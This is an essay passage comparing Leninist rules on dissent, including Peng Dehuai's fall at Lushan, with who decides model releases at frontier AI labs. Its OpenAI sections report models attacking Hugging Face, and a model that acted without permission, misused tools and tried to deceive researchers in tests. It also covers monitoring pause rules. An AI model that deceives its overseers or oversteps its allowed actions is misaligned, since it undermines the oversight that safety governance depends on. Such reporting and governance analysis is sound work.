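The Chinese Communist Party included a protection for dissenters in its version of the rule. Its 1956 constitution let a member who disagreed with a decision reserve his opinion and submit it to the party's leading bodies, as long as he carried out the decision unconditionally in the meantime. On paper, this is close to formal dissent, and the present constitution still contains such a right.

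Three years later the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, tested this. In 1958 Mao Zedong had launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China in a few years by moving peasants into huge communes and having them make steel in small furnaces. Local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. Peng toured his home province of Hunan late that year and saw how false some of the figures were. In July 1959 the leaders met at Lushan to review the campaign, and Mao invited them to discuss its problems.

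On 14 July Peng sent Mao a private letter. He praised the campaign's achievements at some length, then criticised the waste, the exaggerated reports and what he called "petty-bourgeois fanaticism". He published nothing and disobeyed no order, and he was writing to the chairman of his own party. Mao had the letter printed and circulated, and a few senior people spoke up to say they partly agreed with it. On 23 July Mao attacked the letter in a speech. Lenin had only threatened to resign, but Mao said that if the army followed Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another one.

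The Central Committee then met and condemned Peng and three others as an "anti-party clique", with no recorded opposition. Mao removed Peng as defence minister. The charge of forming a clique mattered because it treated a letter and some sympathetic remarks as a faction. If agreeing with a critic counts as organising, a member can hardly use the right to dissent without getting his friends into trouble. Peng appealed in a much longer letter in 1962, without success. Red Guards beat him during the Cultural Revolution, and he died in custody in 1974. The party cleared his name in 1978.

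The Lushan conference also reversed a correction already under way. In the first half of 1959, the leaders, including Mao, had been lowering targets and curbing some of the excesses. After the conference, they started a campaign against "right opportunism" that targeted more than three million officials and party members, and local leaders raised their targets again. Officials who reported shortages now risked appearing to repeat Peng's criticism.

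Estimates of the famine's death toll vary widely. Some demographers who rely on official population figures put it at about 15 to 17 million. The demographer Basil Ashton and colleagues estimated about 30 million in 1984. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng arrived at 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at 45 million or more. These figures cover the whole famine, which began before Lushan, so nobody can say how many people would have lived if Mao had listened. But the death rate peaked in 1960, after the leaders had heard the warning and punished the man who gave it. Judged by what people in the organisation knew at the time, this was a very bad decision.

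### The rule or the circumstances

One reading is that the rule itself was to blame. Members who may not organise against a decision once the party has made it will find it very hard to replace the people who made it. Luxemburg's 1904 warning that the centre would end up doing the party's thinking fits this reading. So does the experience of communist parties that never held power. In 1956 the British historians E. P. Thompson and John Saville, both party members, started a small journal to discuss Stalin's crimes. The British party ordered them to stop and then suspended them. Britain had no civil war or one-party state, yet the party's leaders still used the rule to silence critics. Unlike Zinoviev, the two men were able to resign and go on publishing.

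Schapiro puts more weight on how the Bolsheviks held power. They won under a quarter of some 41 million votes in the elections to the Constituent Assembly, and he argues that a party without majority support has to impose strict discipline on its members to keep ruling. He also stresses the lack of settled law and independent judges. But he largely rejects the idea that things were fundamentally different under Lenin.

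The early cases count against the simplest version of the first reading, that a duty to carry out decisions destroys dissent by itself. From 1917 to early 1921 the Bolsheviks had the same rule and the same leader, yet dissenters published newspapers, ran for election on rival platforms and kept their seats. Civil war is also a weak explanation for the change, because the party tolerated platforms during the fighting and banned them when it had nearly won, although Lenin would have replied that Kronstadt and the hunger were just as dangerous. It is a weak explanation for Lushan too, since the Chinese communists had by then been in power for almost ten years.

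Control of appointments fits the timing better. The economists James Kung and Shuo Chen found some evidence of its effect in the Chinese famine. Provincial leaders who were only alternate members of the Central Committee, and so had a promotion to gain, took more grain from their peasants than full members did. Concern for their careers was enough to keep these men from objecting, so nobody had to forbid it.

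Still, we can't fully separate the effect of appointments from that of the ban on factions in these cases. The Soviet party had both after 1921, and they reinforced each other because the ban stopped critics from organising to win a majority, while appointments ensured that the leaders already had one. To tell the effects apart, we would need a ruling party in which the leaders controlled careers but members could still form factions, or one that banned factions but where local members really chose their own officials. Neither the Soviet party after 1921 nor the Chinese party in 1959 fits either description. Trotsky in 1923 and Peng in 1959 both had to take their complaints to people whose jobs depended on the leaders they were complaining about.

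## Who decides to release a model at frontier AI developers

AI developers set out their rules for releasing dangerous models in their safety frameworks. These frameworks cover only the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a company can settle most launch questions without consulting its framework. But the hypothetical dispute about the filter would fall under such a framework, and the three researchers would need to know who hears their evidence, who makes the decision and who appointed those people.

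### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI was still using this version when it assessed its Astra model in September 2026.

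Staff first run automated tests with warning levels they set in advance, then write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can ask for more tests, including work by outside experts. It can recommend release or, if it finds the safeguards too weak, recommend stronger ones or a more limited launch. OpenAI's public summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes the group's task as advising leadership on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy".

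The group only advises, and the final decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, or decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, and can reappoint members after their one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a majority of members can't issue even a recommendation if the chair disagrees.

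This is a milder form of the Soviet party's problem with appointments. A member of the group who keeps recommending delays needs the chief executive, whose launches are being delayed, to grant them another term. However, OpenAI does not claim that the group outranks the chief executive, whereas Soviet congresses were supposed to outrank the officials who selected their delegates.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the release process. The committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general also secured a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. But OpenAI's framework doesn't require the committee to approve each release, so a launch goes ahead unless the directors learn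 of a problem and step in.

Employees can object in two ways. The Safeguards Report should state any notable limitations of its evidence, so the three researchers could ask for it to include their successful attacks on the filter. Staff can also use OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy to report possible violations of the framework or concerns about how the company is applying it. They may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, although the company can withhold highly sensitive details.

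The researchers would have a good complaint if someone left the attacks out of the report, but a much weaker one if the report described the attacks accurately and leadership still thought the filter adequate. OpenAI promises to investigate breaches of its policy, but this falls short of formal dissent because nothing in the framework obliges leadership or the board to answer a researcher who simply disagrees.

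OpenAI's leadership has some power over the standard as well as the decision. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does with the group's other recommendations. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards in one area if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It must then announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

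### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It uses a much lower threshold for harm: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits to deploying only models whose remaining risk is acceptable, and to documenting why it considers each model's risk acceptable. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

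OpenAI's chief executive or a designee still makes the final decision on deployment. For details of how it decides, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that assigns this authority. When it announced its new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older one "the foundation" of its approach.

OpenAI changed its practice more in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company intended to deploy, and says its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. The reasons included an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI also introduced a rule for responding to its monitoring system. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical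 security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the report is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

Under this rule, training runs and the company's own use of its models stop when working staff are uncertain, and nobody needs to persuade the chief executive first. The same staff don't have this power over releases. Once Astra is ready to launch, leadership weighs their uncertainty along with other evidence.

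Astra also shows how leadership controls the standard. Under version 2, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra might have reached that level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, and said the model needed stronger safeguards. It launched GPT-6 Astra that month. The safeguards may have been good, but OpenAI was under pressure to launch and also decided what counted as adequate.

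OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues. In November, the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Their findings could give the board better evidence than it would get from management alone.

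### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI gave a dedicated Preparedness team the job of testing models, forecasting risks and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about what happened to that team in the summer of 2026.

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to the summary of that report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The article's main concern is that no single team now has a complete view of the risks.

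OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. A spokesperson told the publication that the company had strong research leaders for cyber, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin added that her publication should have asked OpenAI for comment before running its story but hadn't.

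Both accounts describe senior specialists responsible for separate risks, but they differ over whether those specialists still form a team. On OpenAI's account, Jain has an overview of all the risks. But one executive who receives three reports may be less likely to notice a danger that spans two subjects than a team whose members work on them together. The formal chain stayed the same, since version 2 gives leadership the final decision however the company organises its testers. The quality of the evidence that reaches the Safety Advisory Group may have changed, however.

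### Anthropic

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of compliance with the policy, decide whether to release a model. Staff test whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and send the two executives their findings, along with the case for the safeguards. Before the company moves ahead, the executives must send their decision, the reports and the feedback they received to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of the directors.

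This wording implies that either of the two could refuse, so the officer may hold a veto that nobody on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has. How effective the veto is depends on who holds it. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is also a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. A co-founder can probably refuse the chief executive more easily than a hired compliance manager could, but he also has a large personal stake in the company's success.

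The board and the trust receive the decision before a launch and can object, but the policy doesn't require their approval. They have a larger role in changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the officer propose and the board approves after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the release decision starts with the chief executive, and the board has to intervene to undo it.

Staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the officer, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the officer go to the board through a separate route. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These protections go beyond a simple reporting line, but the reporting line only covers breaches, so a researcher who thinks the two executives followed the policy and still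 made the wrong decision has no right to a reply.

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer but dropped an earlier pledge to stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It also began to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. The earlier pledge would have constrained whoever ran the company, so dropping it leaves more to the judgment of the people who make the decision.

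### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind assigns release decisions to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a critical capability level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The model can go to general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. For plans to deal with dangerous capabilities, the company gave three examples of such bodies: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

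Google DeepMind (2025) later added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to its assessments, and in April 2026 it introduced another set of capability levels for some risks. These changes clarify what the company has to decide but don't name the person who makes the final decision. The word "appropriate" also lets the company choose which council considers a model. An employee's objection would have to reach that council, most likely through the safety case.

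The details for the other three companies come from frameworks they published in 2025 and may have revised since. Under Microsoft's framework, staff assess the model before and after adding safeguards and make a recommendation. The executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Employees can report concerns, anonymously or not, through the company's ordinary channels.

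Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, and would not release a high-risk model until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Internal and external researchers would contribute to the assessment, which "senior-level decision-makers" would review. Meta didn't identify these decision-makers, so an outsider can't tell whether the phrase means one executive or a committee.

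xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, planned to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over a model. Owning a risk is different from having the authority to stop a launch, and xAI didn't name anyone with that authority. For the three researchers this would be a serious practical problem, because they could write an excellent memo about the filter without knowing whose decision it was meant to change.

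### Two decisions to hold back

Anthropic made its best-known decision to hold a model back before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, to avoid speeding up the race to build more capable AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, by which time the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

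Anthropic's account uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the person or body that made the choice. There was no published procedure to follow, because the first version of the company's policy didn't come out until September 2023. Its reason was also unusual, because it was less worried about what users would do with Claude than about how competitors would respond. A competitor started the race anyway. The episode shows that a young company's leaders were willing to give up a commercial lead for safety, but it provides little evidence about which decision rule makes that more likely.

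In a more recent case, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

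Jain gave the reasons in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). The model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of how well it follows people's wishes. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal tests.

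Under the Preparedness Framework, deception matters when OpenAI assesses safeguards, although it is not one of the three capabilities the framework tracks. When a model has a dangerous capability, OpenAI can argue that the model won't misuse it on its own, partly by citing low rates of deception. The decision may therefore have followed the usual process, with the Safety Advisory Group finding that this argument no longer held. Leadership could equally have acted on the test results without waiting for the group.

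Jain explained the decision, but it isn't clear that she made it. Under the framework, it belonged to the chief executive or a designee, and she could have been the designee or one of the chief executive's advisers. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without government involvement. He credits the company for it but argues that no private company should make such choices.

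The decision probably hurt OpenAI. Jackson points to users who promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and to the poor timing just before the conference. The decision is therefore decent evidence that a lab run on the executive model can hold back a release when test results are bad enough. But OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model, so by the measures used here the episode may turn out to be a delay rather than a withheld model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, the released predecessor, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The public knows that GPT-6.1 didn't meet OpenAI's standard for release, but not how strict that standard was.

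### A launch that staff called rushed

In May 2024 OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. Two months later the Washington Post reported complaints from people inside the company, one of whom said OpenAI had failed at its own process. They said managers had pressed the safety team to finish a new testing procedure in about a week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe.

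OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the tests had met the company's requirements, but that the team had been under pressure and OpenAI was rethinking how it worked. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release under the framework. The complaint is that OpenAI set the launch date before the testing was done. When a company does this, the tests can still find a problem, but whoever reports it has to ask to postpone a launch that everyone else has already planned around.

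The pressure on testing time continued in 2025. When OpenAI released version 2 of its framework that year, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led preparedness at the time, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may have been right, since faster testing isn't always worse. But automated tests can only look for problems that someone has already thought of, and researchers often need time above all to find new ways past a filter.

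### How the developers compare with the three models

It is easy to get the impression that all these companies let one executive decide after hearing advice. Their documents partly support it.

| Developer | Who makes the final decision | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designee | Executive |
| Microsoft | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Executive |
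| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Executive, with what looks like one veto |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | Committee decision |
| Meta | Unnamed senior decision-makers | Probably executive |
| xAI | Not named | Unclear |

Only OpenAI fits the executive model closely, and its board can still overrule the executive. Microsoft comes close, although several officers may share the decision. Anthropic has one element of the consensus model, a designated reviewer who can apparently refuse a release. This is a very limited form of consensus, because the reviewer is a senior executive and the safety researchers have no such power.

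Google DeepMind is the hardest to place. It has a defined body that decides, as in the binding-decision model, but its councils may not debate openly and may only approve a document that a few managers wrote. Google's published rules also don't cover how a council settles disagreements among its members. It might vote, look for consensus or defer to its chair.

None of these developers lets its staff vote on a release or elect the people who decide. In 1906 Lenin's party promised its members elections and the power to recall their leaders, and asked for obedience in return. AI developers expect employees to carry out release decisions under ordinary employment contracts, without offering them elections or the power of recall.

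## The case for open debate followed by a binding decision

Lenin's defenders and the managers who teach "disagree and commit" want everyone to argue honestly before a decision, then carry it out with enough effort to test whether it was right.

In an introduction to the Red Sails edition of Lenin's (1906) *Freedom to Criticize and Unity of Action*, a writer who signs as "R. D." argues that when a party calls for specific actions, people can judge it by their effects, and that when it doesn't, it should leave its ideas open to discussion. This argument justifies discipline only during a particular campaign. R. D. is scathing about communist groups that suppress discussion while "accomplishing nothing specific to speak about whatsoever". Lenin also thought that debate improved decisions. He ended his article by complaining that the Central Committee had issued its rule on criticism without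 first letting members discuss it, when discussion would have helped the committee avoid its mistakes.

Andrew Grove's *High Output Management* (1983) describes a corporate version of this process at the chipmaker Intel, where Grove was president. The three stages are free discussion, a clear decision and full support from everyone involved, including those who still disagree. Grove thought that the more people disagreed, the more freely they needed to argue. As a warning, he quotes a car executive whose bosses told him as they fired him that people who did well at the company waited to hear their superior's view and then supported it.

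Amazon goes further and makes objecting a duty. In *Disagree and commit*, Tunguz quotes the company's principle that leaders must challenge decisions they disagree with, even when this is "uncomfortable or exhausting". In his 2016 letter to Amazon shareholders, Jeff Bezos recommends asking unconvinced colleagues to "gamble with me on it", and says bosses should give way too. He told the team proposing an Amazon Studios show that he doubted it would be interesting enough, then let them make it.

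But Bezos deferred to the team by choice, not because it had outvoted him. Lashinsky (2017), writing in Fortune, suspected that such cases were the exception. At Intel, too, when discussion produced no agreement, the senior person decided. Companies therefore usually adopt the party's rule that everyone must carry out a decision, but not its practice of voting on it.

John Ousterhout's *Open Decision-Making* describes a process closer to a vote. Ousterhout, who founded two start-ups, polls his staff in public, counts every vote equally and says managers should very rarely override a clear result. By his own account, he did so several times and was wrong every time but one. This is one founder's recollection, but few chief executives volunteer that their overrides were usually wrong.

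### A fair hearing and an unwelcome decision

A lab that launches a model needs help from people who opposed the launch. If they help more willingly after a fair hearing, the lab should give them one before it decides.

The second premise has experimental support. *Building Commitment, Attachment, and Trust in Strategic Decision-Making Teams* (Korsgaard, Schweiger and Sapienza, 1995) reports an experiment with existing management teams rather than groups of strangers. The researchers varied how much consideration members' input received and how much influence members had on the decision. Both affected how fair the managers thought the procedure was, which in turn affected their commitment to the decision, their attachment to the group and their trust in its leader. Perceived fairness explained only part of the effect on these attitudes.

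Lemons and Gilmore, in *Building Commitment Through Strategic Involvement*, studied managers at three levels and found that perceived fairness partly explained the link between their involvement in strategy and their commitment. A review by Bobocel and Mu (2016) describes a robust relation between fairness and commitment across many studies since the 1980s. However, the review concerns commitment to an employer, and someone can be loyal to a company while opposing one of its decisions.

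All this research measures attitudes, and a manager who feels committed to a new strategy may still carry it out badly. Also, a researcher who expects a launch to hurt people has a stronger reason to resist than a manager who lost an argument about strategy.

The main objection is that if a sympathetic meeting makes people more willing to go along with a decision, a company could use hearings to get its staff to accept a dangerous launch. Ousterhout answers that people notice when a manager won't change anything after hearing from them. He writes that such a manager has asked for their agreement, and that ignoring their input doesn't win their support. The experiment partly backs this, because having influence mattered as well as having one's views considered. Still, staff can't always tell whether their evidence changed anyone's mind, so a lab should make the committee answer each objection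 in writing.

### Safeguards that need willing people

People who think a decision was wrong may apply its safeguards half-heartedly, so a duty to carry it out should make the safeguards more reliable. *Why Great Leaders Don't Take Yes for an Answer*, a management text, argues more generally that commitment helps stop objectors from derailing a decision.

A binding decision also makes failures easier to interpret. Dahunsi attributes to Grove the advice to work especially hard on an idea you disagree with, because if it then fails, you know the idea was at fault, not the execution. In the invented case, if attackers get past the filter while the monitoring team is doing careless work, the nine researchers who favoured the launch can blame the monitoring and the three who opposed it can blame the filter. If everyone had done the job properly, the company would know that it needed a better filter.

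However, safety researchers who fear a launch are the least likely people to neglect its safeguards, and they need no rule to make them watch the logs closely. The duty to carry out the decision matters more for the product team, which may have argued against a cap on new accounts and now has to enforce it while customers complain. This is a good reason for discipline, but it suggests that a lab should worry more about the people who wanted fewer restrictions than about its safety dissenters.

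### A known end to the debate

Managers often cut arguments short because they fear they will never end. If everyone knows when the debate will end and that the losers will then cooperate, managers can let people argue much harder without halting work.

There is some evidence that open conflict is healthier than hidden conflict. A former Intel employee writes in HuffPost that a colleague from those days, by then a vice-president at another large technology firm, found Intel "much less passive aggressive" because he always knew where things stood. In a study of eight microcomputer firms (Eisenhardt, 1988), autocratic chief executives engaged in office politics, often covertly, and led their subordinates to do the same. Firms with more of this politics tended to perform poorly, though a sample of eight can't show that the politics was the cause. The study also counts against the usual company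 form of "disagree and commit", because it attributes the problem to concentrated power, and that form concentrates power in a boss who always makes the final decision.

Whoever sets a deadline can end the debate before the safety team has finished testing. Bezos thinks people should make most decisions with about 70 percent of the information they would like. He favours a light process only for decisions that a company can reverse, which wouldn't cover the release of a model that anyone can download. Grove wanted his staff to speak up without fear, and thought their confidence came partly from knowing that "nobody has ever died from making a wrong business decision". AI developers can't give their staff the same reassurance, since they write safety frameworks because their decisions might kill people.

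The best reply is to settle the procedure in advance and use the evidence to decide when the debate ends. Ousterhout writes every argument on a whiteboard, forbids repetition and stops when nobody has a new one. Grove asked six questions before any big decision, including who would decide, by when, and who could veto the result. He had seen surprise vetoes demoralise people who had worked on a decision for a long time, and look like political manoeuvring even when they were justified. A lab could do the same by requiring certain tests before the vote and stating beforehand whether its board may overturn the result.

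A good procedure still depends on the two sides wanting roughly the same thing. Bezos thinks teams with different objectives should take their dispute to senior managers quickly, because more discussion is useless. Lenin's party protected criticism only within the principles of its programme, and a lab's nearest equivalent to that programme is its safety framework. People who accept the framework can argue productively about whether a filter is adequate, but a product team that thinks the whole framework is a nuisance is really disputing the framework itself.

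### A decision to hold back binds too

Companies usually invoke "disagree and commit" to get things done, but the same discipline can also protect a decision to withhold a model. Once a committee has voted to hold a model back, the product team has to accept the result and can't keep reopening the question until it wins.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can take some action alone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some error. If the action is harmful, most members will probably see this, but the one with the most optimistic estimate may not, and that person acts. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated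 what the item is worth.

If each of N people independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, then:

- chance that somebody takes the harmful action = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose five executives can each release a model on their own authority, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of judging an unsafe model safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. If the five must instead vote and accept the majority's decision, at least three of them have to misjudge the model for it to be released, and the chance falls to about 6 percent. The risk falls even though each executive is as likely to err as before, because the most optimistic one can no longer release the model alone.

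Few labs let five executives each release a model, but the same arithmetic applies when one committee decides repeatedly. If a committee has a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model each time it is asked, and its errors are independent, it has a 67 percent chance of approving the model at least once in five requests. The true figure would be lower because the same people would be looking at much the same evidence each time, though fatigue would push it back up. Bezos calls "You've worn me down" an awful way to make decisions, and warns that without quick escalation "whoever has more stamina carries the decision". In a dispute over release, the safety team has to win every time because the product team needs only one approval.

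The strongest objection is that removing the curse doesn't require a debate or a vote. Bostrom and colleagues show that letting the tallest person decide would also remove it, because only one estimate would count. Letting a chief executive decide would work just as well. They reply that a majority vote effectively uses the group's middle estimate, so one person's bias or error matters much less. Five executives who all want the same launch would gain little from voting, because they share the same bias. When anyone can block an action, as in the consensus model, the curse works in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides.

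### The same argument against a lone leaker

Suppose the company votes to launch, and one of the three researchers considers publishing the method for bypassing the filter. Publication might force the company to fix the filter, but it might also teach attackers to use the method. If 100 employees know the method, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do more good than harm, the chance that somebody publishes is about 87 percent. Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar case, in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing is too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference.

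The proposed remedy is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which is close to the rule Lenin defended in 1906. A researcher may still believe the company is wrong but should leave the decision to the group.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether people need such a rule. A careful researcher could ask why none of the other 99 has published, and publish only if the case for it looks overwhelming. In Bostrom and colleagues' own model, this caution removes much of the loss, and the evidence needed before acting roughly doubles when the group grows from two people to four. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation, which requires a good guess about how many others could act and how independent their judgments are.

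History provides a more serious objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in response, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the failures. They also suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have backed Ellsberg. If people are already too deferential, the curse may push them closer to the right amount of independence.

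The last reply weakens the case against leakers at an AI lab. Employees who could lose their jobs and shares have strong reasons to stay quiet whatever they think, so the silence of 99 colleagues doesn't show that they oppose speaking out. The case is much stronger against publishing an attack method, which nobody can take back, than against telling a regulator that the filter is weak.

### What the case depends on

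A vote has to be able to go either way. Ousterhout doesn't count a five-to-two result as agreement if the five all come from one department and the two from another. When Intel had to choose between two sites for a factory in the Philippines, Grove put two managers from construction and two from manufacturing on the deciding group, because the departments wanted different things. If a release committee had one safety researcher and eight people whose bonuses depend on the launch, the result of its vote would be predictable. If a manager decides instead, the lab at least owes the dissenters a real hearing, which requires that the manager hasn't already promised the launch to customers.

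The duty must also be narrow, and staff need to know its limits beforehand. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a leak to the press and ask for open debate and clear procedures. They write that if conduct that was normal one month can get people fired the next, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". Whoever is right about the dismissals, staff who can't tell what the duty forbids will probably keep quiet about things it allows.

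Finally, people must be able to reopen the decision. Grove's diagram of the ideal process includes a path marked "if wrong", and Ousterhout reconsiders a decision only when someone brings significant new information. He keeps a record of the original arguments to check whether the information is new. This test suits a lab because it treats both sides alike. The three researchers could reopen a launch by finding an easier way past the filter. The product team could reopen a decision to withhold by showing that a new filter stops the known attacks, but not by presenting the same sales forecast again.

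## The cases for consensus and for a single executive

Even after an open debate and a fair vote, the majority of a release committee can overrule the only members who know how to break the model's safety filter. Supporters of consensus would let any one of those members stop the launch. Supporters of a single executive distrust the committee because none of its members is personally accountable for the result.

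### The launch poll

NASA uses something close to the consensus model to decide whether to launch astronauts. Before Artemis II, a mission to carry four of them around the moon, managers held a flight readiness review at which the teams had to declare themselves "go" or "no go". NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) reports a "go" result, provided that staff finished the remaining open work. Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, told reporters that all the teams had agreed, according to Michigan Public (2026).

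The launch director polls the team again on launch day. NASA scheduled this final poll for 17 minutes before liftoff, during a planned pause in the countdown. Each person polled speaks for a particular system, and a problem can also stop the countdown without a poll. With 52 minutes left, one of two batteries in the escape system showed the wrong temperature. Newsday reported that NASA could not go past the six-minute mark until it trusted the batteries. The range safety team also had trouble communicating with the system that destroys the rocket if it flies off course. KTVU's *Watch live* reported that an operator went to fetch shuttle-era equipment to test the link, and that NASA would have called off the launch without confirmation that the link worked.

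The battery objection was not put to a majority vote. A veto is tolerable in that case because the objection concerns one system, somebody can usually check it within hours, and the team knows what would settle it. It is much harder to settle whether outsiders will get past an AI model's filter, but a lab could copy part of the arrangement by setting limits before testing. For example, it might decide not to launch while any known attack gets past the filter more than once in a thousand attempts. A reviewer who blocked the launch would then point to a measurement, and the product team would know what to fix.

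NASA also requires agreement well before launch day. Under its rules for space projects, accepting a remaining safety risk requires the formal agreement of specialists called technical authorities, whose funding is independent of the project's managers. When human safety is at stake, the people taking the risk, or their official representatives, must also consent. A lab can appoint similar specialists, but it can't get consent from everyone a model's release puts at risk, such as a hospital whose network an attacker later breaks into with the model's help.

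### Rough consensus at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that the internet runs on, makes decisions by rough consensus so that no one person has a veto. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains that if the group required full agreement, one stubborn person could stop all work by repeating "No!" Under rough consensus, the chair of a working group can go ahead despite an objection, though the objector can appeal. The group must first have properly considered the objection and either answered it or decided that the problem isn't serious enough to hold up the work.

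Resnick advises chairs to ask "Can anyone not live with choice A?" instead of asking whether everyone likes it. This separates people who would have preferred something else from people who think the choice won't work. The chair then asks for reasons, and the group has to deal with them.

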